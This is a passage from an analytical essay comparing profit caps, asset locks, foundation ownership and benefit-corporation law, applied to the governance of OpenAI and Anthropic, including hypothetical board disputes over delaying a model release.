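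The dividend cap affects few community interest companies (CICs). In November 2013, 78% of them had no shareholders and 10% could pay dividends only to other asset-locked organizations. The remaining 12%, or 1,107 companies, could pay dividends to private investors. The regulator has loosened the limits on payments twice.

| From | Share of profits payable as dividends | Yearly dividend per share | Interest on loans tied to performance |
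|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 35% | Bank of England base rate plus 5 points | Base rate plus 4 points |
| 2010 | 35% | 20% of the share's paid-up value | 10% |
| October 2014 | 35% | No separate limit | 20% |

The limit on interest stops investors from avoiding the dividend cap by lending to the company and taking its profits as interest. The limit per share caused the most trouble. Suppose four founders each hold one £1 share and the company makes a profit of £2,858. The 35% rule would let them share £1,000, but under the 2010 rules each could receive only 20p. The CIC Regulator's *Changes to the dividend and interest caps for community interest companies* (2013) uses a similar example to explain why raising the percentage again would not have helped.

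### Whether the cap deterred investors

When the regulator of community interest companies (CICs) asked in 2013 whether the two dividend limits were too cumbersome and discouraged investment, 22 of 38 respondents said yes and 9 said no. Funders and investors were prominent among those who said yes, and organizations close to the cooperative movement were prominent among those who said no. One fund manager said its funds had never invested in a CIC and were very unlikely to under the existing rules. The regulator also noted that over 95% of ordinary companies had shareholders, compared with less than a quarter of CICs.

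This is fairly weak evidence that the cap deterred capital. Investors have an interest in higher returns, and many community groups do not need shareholders. Raising the limit in 2010 did not lead more CICs to issue shares. The regulator blamed the complexity of the rules and had some evidence for this, since almost every CIC that had declared a dividend had miscalculated it. But very few had declared one, and most CICs may have had too little profit for any cap to matter.

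The CIC Regulator's *New dividend and performance related interest caps now in place* (2014) announced the end of the per-share limit on dividends. The number of CICs grew from 8,666 in November 2013 to more than 42,000 in February 2026, according to a letter from the government spokesperson Baroness Anderson (2026). This growth doesn't show that looser limits attracted capital, because the number was already rising quickly under the old limits and most CICs had no shareholders to benefit from the change.

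It is also hard to tell how well the lock works. The *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) records 36 complaints, none about asset transfers, and no formal investigations. In the same year 3,832 CICs dissolved, and any with assets left should have passed them to another asset-locked organization. The regulator spent about £380,000 that year, or roughly £10 per company. Preston (2026), in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, suspects that few people complain because few know the regulator exists. The Fundraising Regulator, a separate body, received 73 complaints about CICs in a year.

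### Indivisible reserves and limited-dividend housing

An Italian cooperative must put at least 30% of its yearly profit into a reserve. At Sacmi, a maker of ceramics machinery founded by nine workers in Imola in 1919, the reserves are indivisible, so members cannot share them out when they retire or when the business closes. If an Italian cooperative becomes an ordinary company, its net assets, apart from the capital its members paid in, go to a fund that promotes cooperatives. Under such a rule, the Halifax's customers would have had little to gain from conversion. The disadvantage is that members near retirement may prefer higher pay to investments whose value they cannot take with them.

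New York's Mitchell-Lama housing programme, which began in 1955, relied on a cap instead. In return for cheap mortgages and lower property taxes, developers of middle-income housing accepted a limit on their profits, originally 6% a year on the money they had invested. The programme attracted private capital, but public subsidies made up for the low return. The cap held down profits while it applied, but no permanent lock kept the buildings in the programme. Most owners could leave after 20 years by paying off the mortgage, and owners of tens of thousands of apartments did so once market rents had risen.

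### OpenAI's cap of 100 times

OpenAI (2019) announced a cap on returns for both investors and employees, with anything above it going to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds and negotiated each one separately, so there was no single cap. Microsoft was not among the first investors, according to Fortune (2019). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts the caps of investors, including Microsoft, at "up to" 100 times.

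If an investor puts in an amount I and has a multiple m, the most she can receive is

m × I

Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 1% of a company worth $1 billion, and her return is capped at 100 times her investment. She can receive at most $1 billion. Her 1% is worth that much only when the company is worth $100 billion, so at $50 billion she has $500 million and the cap has no effect. If later share sales halve her stake to 0.5%, the company must reach $200 billion before the cap limits her return.

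A lower multiple is therefore not always stricter. An investor who buys in when the company is worth $100 billion, with a cap of 10 times the investment, does not reach that cap until the company is worth $1 trillion. Until then, he has the same reason to want higher profits as an investor without a cap.

Some people thought in 2019 that a cap of 100 times an investment was too high to distinguish OpenAI from other start-ups, TechCrunch reported. But OpenAI grew enough for the cap to matter. The terms of the 2025 recapitalization imply a value of about $500 billion, and a funding round in March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Assuming the first investors bought in at a valuation of $3 billion, they would have reached their cap when the company was worth $300 billion without dilution, or $600 billion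 if later share sales had halved their stakes.

OpenAI may have weakened the cap before abolishing it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, and adds that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. Compounded, that would raise a cap of 100 times the investment to about 249 times after five years and 619 times after ten. An investment would have to grow faster than 20% a year to reach its cap.

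OpenAI also had something like an asset lock on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. It promised that AGI licences would benefit the nonprofit and the rest of humanity rather than investors. Under the October 2025 agreement, however, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models last until 2032 and include models built after AGI is achieved.

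The profit cap was a contract between OpenAI and its investors, so it was closer to the voluntary clauses that Local Trust describes than to the statutory asset lock on a community interest company (CIC). OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

### What replaced the cap in 2025

The recapitalization gave everyone ordinary stock with no limit on its return. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the OpenAI Foundation held 26%, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion.

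The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take average growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" but gives no amount.

At the end of 2025, the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to shares (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, though the recapitalization had closed only two months before the year ended. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from the risks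 of AI.

### When the old claim was worth more

Let C be the most that all capped investors and employees could receive, and V the total value OpenAI eventually has to distribute. In a simplified version of the old structure, the nonprofit received nothing until the others had reached their caps, and then received V − C. A 26% stake pays it 0.26V. The old claim is worth more when

V − C > 0.26V, or V > C / 0.74

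In this hypothetical example, C is $740 billion, which puts the break-even point at exactly $1 trillion. For comparison, the last column applies the CIC rule that at least 65% of profits must be kept for the mission. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Value to distribute | Nonprofit's share under the old cap | 26% stake | 65% under the CIC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 130 | 325 |
| 1,000 | 260 | 260 | 650 |
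| 2,000 | 1,260 | 520 | 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 9,260 | 2,600 | 6,500 |

A community interest company's (CIC's) cap limits investors' share of profit from the first pound. OpenAI's cap let investors take all the profit up to a very high total and none after that. The nonprofit therefore stood to receive little unless profits were extraordinarily high, in which case it would receive a huge amount.

Even a small chance of an extraordinary outcome could make the old claim more valuable than the 26% stake. If V has a 10% chance of being $10 trillion and is otherwise $500 billion, the old claim is worth $926 billion on average and the 26% stake $377 billion. The old claim is worth more on average if the chance of the higher figure is above about 2%.

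The example leaves out the warrant, which would add to the Foundation's share in the best outcomes, and future share sales, which would reduce the 26%. Under the old structure, new investors would have raised C by adding capped claims, and a cap that rose by 20% a year would also have raised it. The calculation also doesn't account for when the money arrives, although $130 billion in stock now may be more useful to a charity than a larger sum decades later.

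The biggest omission is that V may depend on the structure. If investors had refused to put enough money into a capped company, OpenAI might have had $700 billion to distribute instead of $2 trillion. In the example, the nonprofit would then have received nothing under the old cap, compared with $520 billion from its new stake.

### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' case

Sam Altman wrote in a letter to employees that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions (OpenAI, 2025). He said the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as if one organization might dominate AGI development, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI also wanted a simpler structure. The CIC regulator had likewise sought simplicity in 2013, but it removed only one of two dividend limits and kept the asset lock.

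Altman's point about competition is weaker than it looks. If rivals keep OpenAI's profits moderate, its investors will never reach a high cap, so keeping it costs them little. If OpenAI becomes enormously profitable anyway, the original reason for the cap still applies. The need for capital is a better argument, since some investors had made their money conditional on a restructuring. They may have disliked the complexity of the old terms. They may also have expected OpenAI to become so valuable that the cap would cost them a great deal, in which case it was also worth a great deal to the nonprofit.

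Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In his view, the nonprofit was giving up its claim on the trillions OpenAI might make if AGI went well and "shouldn't sell it cheap". OpenAI's own forecast supports him. In 2019, the company said that if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe investors and employees. If V were only ten times C, the nonprofit would have received 90% of V under the old cap, compared with 26% under the restructure, before counting the warrant.

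OpenAI replies that the warrant gives the Foundation more if the company becomes extremely valuable. But the share price must first rise tenfold, which would value OpenAI at about $5 trillion if it issued no more shares. In the hypothetical example, the nonprofit gives up $740 billion when the company is worth $2 trillion, well before the warrant would pay anything.

However, if the old claim paid the nonprofit only when OpenAI became enormously valuable, a risky strategy might have looked better for the nonprofit's finances than a safe one. A 26% stake rises and falls with the company's value, so the Foundation has something to lose even if OpenAI never becomes enormously valuable. But investors near their caps would have had little to gain from further risks, and the recapitalization gave them a reason to want more growth.

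An asset lock allows an organization to exchange one asset for another if it receives full value, so the dispute is mainly about the price. The nonprofit's board approved the terms unanimously after advice from independent financial advisers, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring. Estimates of the value still differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they depend on how likely people think an extraordinary outcome is. OpenAI's critics probably have the better argument if its 2019 expectations were reasonable, but the 26% stake may have been a good bargain if the cap would have kept the company from raising the money it needed.

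The Foundation must still use its wealth for charitable purposes, but it does not have to keep its OpenAI shares. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the company's board through a special share. If it sold at full value, the Foundation would keep the money but no longer share in OpenAI's later growth.

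### Caps and locks at other labs

No other leading commercial lab is known to have adopted a profit cap or an asset lock. In Lévesque's comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, only OpenAI has ever had a cap. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does not limit what its shareholders can earn. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which may receive more shares as the company's value rises, is more like the OpenAI Foundation's warrant than a profit cap. Charities that do AI research, such as the Allen Institute for AI, have no owners, so they need no profit cap, but they cannot sell equity to pay for computing power.

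Anthropic would now find it difficult to introduce a cap. Investors bought its shares on the understanding that their returns had no limit, and they would want compensation for accepting one. OpenAI set its cap when it had about 100 employees and its future profits were still speculative, which is probably the easiest time to persuade investors to accept a cap.

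## Control by foundations, trusts and special shares

Limiting investors' returns does not determine who runs the company. A company can give votes and profits to different people, so that investors do not choose the directors. Anthropic gives most of the power to choose directors to its founders and a trust, while OpenAI gives it to a charity.

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business, usually because the founder of the business left it the shares. Such foundations have controlled some Danish and German companies for over a century. The arrangement is rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law generally stops private foundations from owning more than a fifth of a business.

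### Industrial foundations in Denmark and Germany

A founder sets up an industrial foundation by giving it shares and a charter, and cannot take the shares back. The foundation has no owners, so a bidder cannot buy it. A bidder can buy the company only if the foundation's board agrees.

Founders have divided votes and profits in several ways. Patagonia, an American maker of outdoor clothing, did something similar with a trust in 2022.

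| Company | Who holds the votes | Who receives the profits |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk (medicines) | Novo Nordisk Foundation, about three quarters | The foundation, a little over a quarter; other shareholders, the rest |
| Carlsberg (beer) | Carlsberg Foundation, about three quarters | The foundation, about 30%; other shareholders, the rest |
| Zeiss (optics) | Carl Zeiss Foundation, all | The same foundation, all |
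| Bosch (engineering) | A separate industrial trust, about 93% | A charitable foundation without votes, about 94% |
| Patagonia (clothing) | Patagonia Purpose Trust, all | Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit with 98% of the shares and no votes |

The Carlsberg Foundation, which the brewer J. C. Jacobsen created in 1876, shows how a foundation can relax its ownership rules without losing control of a company. Its charter once required it to own more than half of Carlsberg's capital, which limited how many new shares the brewery could sell. In 2007 the foundation lowered that requirement to a quarter but kept its majority of the votes. Carlsberg then raised money from investors and joined in buying the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

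Foundations also use their votes. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted to replace much of Novo Nordisk's board after the company lost ground in the American market for obesity drugs. The chairman and six other directors disagreed with the foundation about the extent of the changes and announced they would leave. The foundation's chairman, a former chief executive of the company, became chairman of the company's board the following month. The foundation clearly had control, but it used that control to improve the business.

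### What researchers found about foundation ownership

The economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues compared Danish companies owned by foundations with other Danish companies in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). Foundations kept their shares longer than other owners did, and their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had found in 2004 that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as the others. This surprised economists, because a foundation's board members don't get richer when the company does well.

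The survival result has a selection problem. Founders rarely give a foundation a company that is about to fail, and companies that fail early never come under foundation ownership. Suppose ownership has no effect on survival, and 5% of young companies and 2% of established ones close each year. About 36% of new companies would last 20 years. If foundations took over only established companies, about 67% of those would last another 20 years. Comparing companies of the same age and size removes part of the problem, but it doesn't account for differences between founders. Someone who gives a company to a foundation may have managed it cautiously all along.

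A larger problem with applying these studies to AI labs is that they measure business performance. Many industrial foundations have charters that make the company's success part of their purpose, so running the company profitably is nearly the same as staying faithful to the mission. The Danish record is good evidence that foundations can resist takeovers and keep a company going for generations, but it offers little evidence about whether they would hold back a profitable product because it was dangerous. Denmark's Augustinus Foundation, for example, supports the arts and is also, through a holding company, a large shareholder in a maker of cigars and pipe tobacco.

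Foundation-owned companies also tend to borrow little and grow from their own profits. This suits a business such as a brewery better than a lab with $895 billion of commitments.

### Distance from managers, exit and income

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Thomsen compared foundations with one another in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). They studied 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and found higher profits where the foundation's directors were more distant from the company's managers, for instance because fewer people served on both boards. They argue that directors who don't run the company can judge it as an owner would. The finding is a correlation and concerns profit, but people who helped make a decision are probably poor judges of it by any standard, including safety.

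*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws on the same research and adds that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors identify strongly with their role as owners. This identification takes time to develop, and the chapter expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees will develop it on one-year terms.

Restrictions on selling matter because a foundation or trust that can sell its control of a company may eventually receive an offer it finds hard to refuse. The Carl Zeiss Foundation's statute bars it from selling its shares in the company. Carlsberg's foundation can sell some of its shares but must keep a majority of the votes.

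It is less clear that a controlling body needs income from the company. Dividends let a foundation hire its own advisers and withstand a long dispute with management, but they also give it a reason to want higher profits. Bosch's industrial trust has controlled the company since the 1960s while receiving almost none of its profits, so a controlling body may not need a share of the profits as long as managers cannot cut off its funding. No study has tested exit or income separately.

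### Purpose trusts at Patagonia and Anthropic

A trust normally holds property for particular people, its beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustee neglects their interests. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries, so its creator must give someone else the right to enforce its terms.

Patagonia's founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family put all of the company's voting shares into a purpose trust in September 2022. The other shares went to Holdfast Collective, which spends its income on protecting nature and the climate. Nobody can buy Patagonia without the trust's consent. But members of the family and their close advisers oversee the trust, and four years is too short a time to know what will happen once they are gone.

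Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023 and gave it the same purpose as the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees have elected their successors since. Trustees are not allowed to have a financial interest in the company. The trust's power grew in stages. Anthropic promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that at the end of 2023 they still elected only one of five directors.

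By the time Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, the trust could elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26 and later amended, set out five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that only one was for sale.

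| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | One share with 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share that elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters only | No |
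| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

Class A and Class F shareholders elect the three remaining directors together, so Founder LLC decides who they are. Each founder who remains a member has one vote in Founder LLC, and the majority directs its single share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders who agree can therefore win any general vote of shareholders. Their ordinary shares would not have given them this power. Each founder had between 241 and 245 million Class A shares, counting some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders' combined holding is roughly an eighth of the shares outstanding at the listing.

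The New York Times Company has long had a similar arrangement. A family trust owns most of a class of stock whose holders elect about 70% of the company's directors, and ordinary shareholders elect the rest. But the family receives dividends on its shares, while Anthropic's trustees gain nothing when the company does well.

Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats the company as "controlled" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, KSL reported. She is one of the founders, a sister of the chief executive and the chair of the board. Most of the directors and all members of the audit and compensation committees are independent.

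### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's legal advisers described the trust's original rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The company could sue to enforce the trust, as could groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. Major changes to the trust normally needed the trustees' consent, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without that consent. The advisers presented this as protection against trustees who acted badly.

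The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that if a few large investors could reach the majority required for this exception, the trustees would keep their power only as long as investors tolerated it. Anthropic had not said how large the majority had to be, so outsiders could not judge how serious the danger was.

The right to sue has a similar weakness. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that shareholders might sue trustees who damaged the company but would be very unlikely to sue trustees who allowed an unsafe and profitable strategy.

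The public listing changed who can overrule the trustees. Large partners such as Amazon hold stock without general votes, and public investors have less than half of the general vote. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees' Class E shares carry votes on only a few matters, presumably including this one. If he is right, the trust is now safer from outside investors but depends more on the people whose decisions it is meant to check.

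### A hypothetical dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. Three of its seven directors want three more months of safety testing, but the chief executive wants to release the model at once because a competitor has just overtaken the company.

The managers and the board decide on the release, and the trustees have no vote. Three of the four directors elected by the trust want to wait, but the fourth sides with the three chosen by Founder LLC, and the board approves the release by four votes to three.

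The trustees can now remove the director who disagreed with them and elect someone who favours more testing. If nobody else changes sides, a new vote goes four to three for the delay. But the trustees have to hear about the dispute and find a replacement before the model is released. They also can't tell the new director how to vote, because every director has a personal legal duty to balance shareholders' interests with the public's.

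The trustees could not dismiss the chief executive if he released the model anyway. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove any employee, and NDTV Profit found no such power in the prospectus. But the board can dismiss him with four votes.

The founders would then have to decide whether to accept the delay. Their 50.1% does not let them remove directors whom the trust elected. They could try to persuade employees, who would have money at stake, to help them overrule the trust. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. A 10% fall would cost shareholders $175 billion. The founders would lose about $16 billion of that, most of it promised to charity, and the trustees would lose nothing.

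Employees could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. After that crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could.

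Israel was right that the structures differ. Anthropic's trustees act through directors, most disputes would stay inside the boardroom, and the directors are also responsible for the company's finances. But the sequence above ends much like OpenAI's, with directors who have the legal power to decide and staff who can seriously harm the company in response. The trustees would be in a stronger position if employees thought the safety concern was real, so the outcome would depend heavily on how well the directors explained their decision.

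The trustees might also do nothing, either because they agree with the chief executive or because they decide that a three-month delay was not worth a fight. Outsiders could not tell from the share structure whether the trustees had thought about it carefully.

### After the founders leave

Class F disappears once most of the founders have left. KSL reported that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year to a three-year term. Companies once used such boards to slow hostile takeovers. Even without the founders, investors who bought most of Anthropic's stock could elect only three of the seven directors, and doing so would take several years.

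Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic in the long term. Until then, the founders can largely run it themselves. This order makes some sense if the founders are the people most committed to the mission, as they may well be. But it offers less protection if their own judgment changes as the company grows, because the trust gains its full power only after they have left.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who does not share its mission acquires the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the charter's rules on the company's public benefit purpose, but a hostile holder could choose the four directors who interpreted those rules.

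### The OpenAI Foundation's Class N share

The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it almost complete control over who joins or leaves the board of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. This control does not depend on the Foundation's 26% economic stake. Anthropic also has a Class N stock, but it is unrelated and carries no general voting rights.

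Class N also gives the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", according to Bracy and her co-author Orson Aguilar, whose coalition of more than 50 organizations has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring. On paper, this is stronger than any power Anthropic's trust has, because in the same dispute over a release, the Foundation could overrule the company without first replacing a director.

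But Bracy and Aguilar note that OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define the phrase. A decision to release a model with known weaknesses is surely about safety. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers a decision to cut the testing budget, or to sign a contract that makes a later delay expensive. That depends on who interprets it, and at OpenAI largely the same people would do so for both the foundation and the company.

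When the 2025 recapitalization closed, every director of OpenAI Group also sat on the Foundation's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Bret Taylor chaired both boards. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who leads the Foundation's safety and security committee, was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board, though he could attend its meetings as an observer.

In the hypothetical dispute, directors of OpenAI Group could approve a release and then meet as directors of the Foundation to decide whether to overrule that decision. Their legal duties would differ in the second role, because a charity's directors must put its mission first. People can take such a change of role seriously, as judges and trustees often do. But Altman would be helping to supervise himself, and to block the release his colleagues would have to find fault with a decision they had just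 made.

A shared board has the advantage that its members know what the company is doing, which outside trustees may not. It also makes another conflict like that of November 2023 less likely. Most of the directors at that time had little to do with the company's daily work, and almost none of its staff trusted them. OpenAI's structure avoids such a conflict mainly by making the Foundation and the company unlikely to disagree.

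### Independence, exit and income at the two labs

Anthropic's trustees are more independent of management than the Foundation's directors. They own no shares, and since the first appointments they have chosen new trustees themselves. But their short terms weaken that independence, and turnover has been high. By the time *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* appeared in 2025, two of the original five had left without being replaced. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson left later, when Anthropic announced that the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was joining. The chair was then the only founding trustee still serving.

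The trustees' expertise has changed too. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Recent additions include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. That seems a fair description of the appointments. But former central bankers and judges are used to making unpopular decisions, and they are less likely than AI researchers to depend on a lab for their next job.

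Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has an exit rule as firm as Zeiss's. The OpenAI Foundation can sell its economic stake but keep its votes, roughly as Carlsberg's foundation did in 2007 when it accepted a smaller share of the capital. Anthropic's weak point is that other people may be able to overrule the trust, a risk that a foundation doesn't face if it owns most of a company's votes outright.

The Foundation comes much closer to the Danish model on income, since its shares make it one of the richest charities in the world. But nearly all of that wealth depends on OpenAI's success, so a costly safety decision would also reduce what the Foundation can give away. It could reduce this dependence by selling shares without giving up control, which it holds through Class N. Anthropic's trust has no claim on the company's profits, which removes a motive for drift but also leaves the trustees with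 no share income to pay for their own technical advice if they ever have to challenge the company's.

### How supporters and critics read these structures

Anthropic told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Supporters can point out that the founders left OpenAI together over safety and have not split up since, and can argue that sharing power among seven people is safer than one person's control of SpaceX or Meta. The company also acknowledged in its prospectus, which UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* summarized, that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders. The founders will keep their voting power no matter how little stock they own.

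*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that this arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns. It objects that a few people will decide how safe Claude should be and who may use it, and that neither customers nor shareholders can replace them. Seven colleagues who have worked together for a decade may also check one another less than seven strangers would.

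Bracy and Aguilar make nearly the opposite complaint about OpenAI. They warn investors that a charity with a duty to put its mission above the share price could damage their returns, and they want the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI explain the risk before it sells shares to the public. Anyone worried about mission drift should hope this risk is real, because it would mean the Foundation was willing to put the mission first. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so one would expect the Foundation's directors always to agree with the company's, in which case investors would have much less reason to worry.

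## Benefit corporation status and promises made at acquisition

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) applies to all directors of OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses, regardless of who appoints them. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 and relied on conditions in the sale to protect its mission. A benefit charter and a buyer's promise both let managers put a mission ahead of profit, but they bind a company only if someone who cares about the mission can enforce them.

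### What Delaware law requires of directors

Delaware's statute, *Public Benefit Corporations*, sets no weights for the three interests that a PBC's directors must balance. A director meets the balancing duty if the decision is informed, free of personal conflicts, and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a conflict, so a director with a large stake may vote on a delay that would lower the share price.

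Only stockholders can sue over the balance, because directors owe no duty to the public the mission is meant to benefit. The stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's public offering made a lawsuit much easier, because stockholders now need only $2 million in shares instead of 2% of the company, which was worth about $30 billion at its listing. OpenAI is still unlisted, so its stockholders need the full 2%, which was worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation. The lower threshold also helps stockholders sue if they think a lab spends too much on safety.

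A stockholder who won would probably get a court order rather than money. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith if the directors had no conflict of interest.

| Subject | Default rule | What a company can add |
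|---|---|---|
| Progress report | To stockholders, at least every two years | More frequent or public reports |
| Measure of progress | The board chooses its own | An outside standard or certification |
| Unbalanced decision without a conflict | Not disloyal | Treatment as disloyalty |

The benefit corporation's report must include objectives, standards, facts and an assessment, but the board both sets the objectives and judges whether the company has met them. An AI lab could measure progress by the number of safety papers it publishes and report success even in a year when it halved its testing.

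### A delayed release and a lost sale

Suppose a publicly traded lab can either release a model now or test it for three more months and lose $5 billion in revenue. Its safety team estimates that the extra testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%.

Whether the board waits or releases the model, a stockholder who sues over lost revenue or too little testing will probably lose, because the directors studied the estimate and a reasonable person could accept either choice. A lawsuit over too little testing would have a better chance if the directors had never read the estimate, or if one of them owned a business that was waiting for the model.

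Directors of an ordinary corporation could usually delay the release too, by arguing that an accident would hurt the company in the long run. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that some scholars find PBC status nearly redundant for this reason. PBC status matters more when directors admit that stockholders may never benefit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that directors of the classified-ads site Craigslist had adopted to protect its community spirit. The judge held that such a goal must eventually bring some value to stockholders. A PBC's directors could state that goal openly.

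Directors of a benefit corporation may also have more freedom when they sell the company. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who sell control must normally seek the best price (the Revlon duty). A recent opinion about MPower Financing, a student lender, was the first to consider how that rule fits with the balancing duty, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026). If other judges follow it, a lab's board could turn down the highest bidder because of that bidder's safety record. This would weaken one cause of amoral drift, the belief that directors must maximize share value. But the board could also choose the less careful bidder.

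No court is known to have ordered a PBC's directors to give the public benefit more weight, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* found very little public litigation of any kind about a company's purpose. This may be because boards have behaved well, but it may also be because only stockholders can sue, and they seldom object to high profits.

### The vote to drop the status

In 2020, Delaware made it easier for companies to become a PBC or stop being one. Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explains that lawmakers lowered the required approval from two thirds of outstanding shares to a majority. They also ended stockholders' special right to make a converting company buy them out at a price set by a court.

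A board must still propose the change before stockholders vote, and a charter can require a larger majority. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote could be enough to approve it under the default rule, but the company's trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, the Foundation could replace directors who proposed dropping the status. The status is therefore a weaker barrier than these controls over the board.

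Delaware law prevents one way of abandoning a charitable mission. A nonprofit corporation without stock cannot merge with a PBC, so OpenAI could not have merged its nonprofit into the business.

### Listed benefit corporations and Etsy's lost certification

Several listed companies have had the status for years without much visible conflict. The insurer Lemonade went public as a PBC in 2020 and gives some leftover premiums to charities its customers choose. Warby Parker, which sells glasses and also donates them, did the same in 2021. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, was already listed when its shareholders voted almost unanimously to convert in 2021.

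These companies are a poor guide to how benefit corporation status would affect an AI lab. Veeva's public benefit includes making the industries it serves more productive, which is also what its customers pay for, so it is hard to think of a profitable decision that would clearly break that promise. The near-unanimous vote also suggests that investors did not expect the new status to cost them much.

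B Corp certification is separate from benefit corporation status, despite the similar name. The nonprofit B Lab awards it to companies that score well enough on a review of how they treat workers, customers, communities and the environment. A company can be a PBC without the certificate, and it loses the certificate if it stops meeting B Lab's conditions.

The craft marketplace Etsy earned B Lab's certification in 2012 and went public in 2015. B Lab required certified companies to become benefit corporations where the law allowed it. In 2017, after pressure from investors, Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut many jobs. It then let its certification lapse rather than become a benefit corporation.

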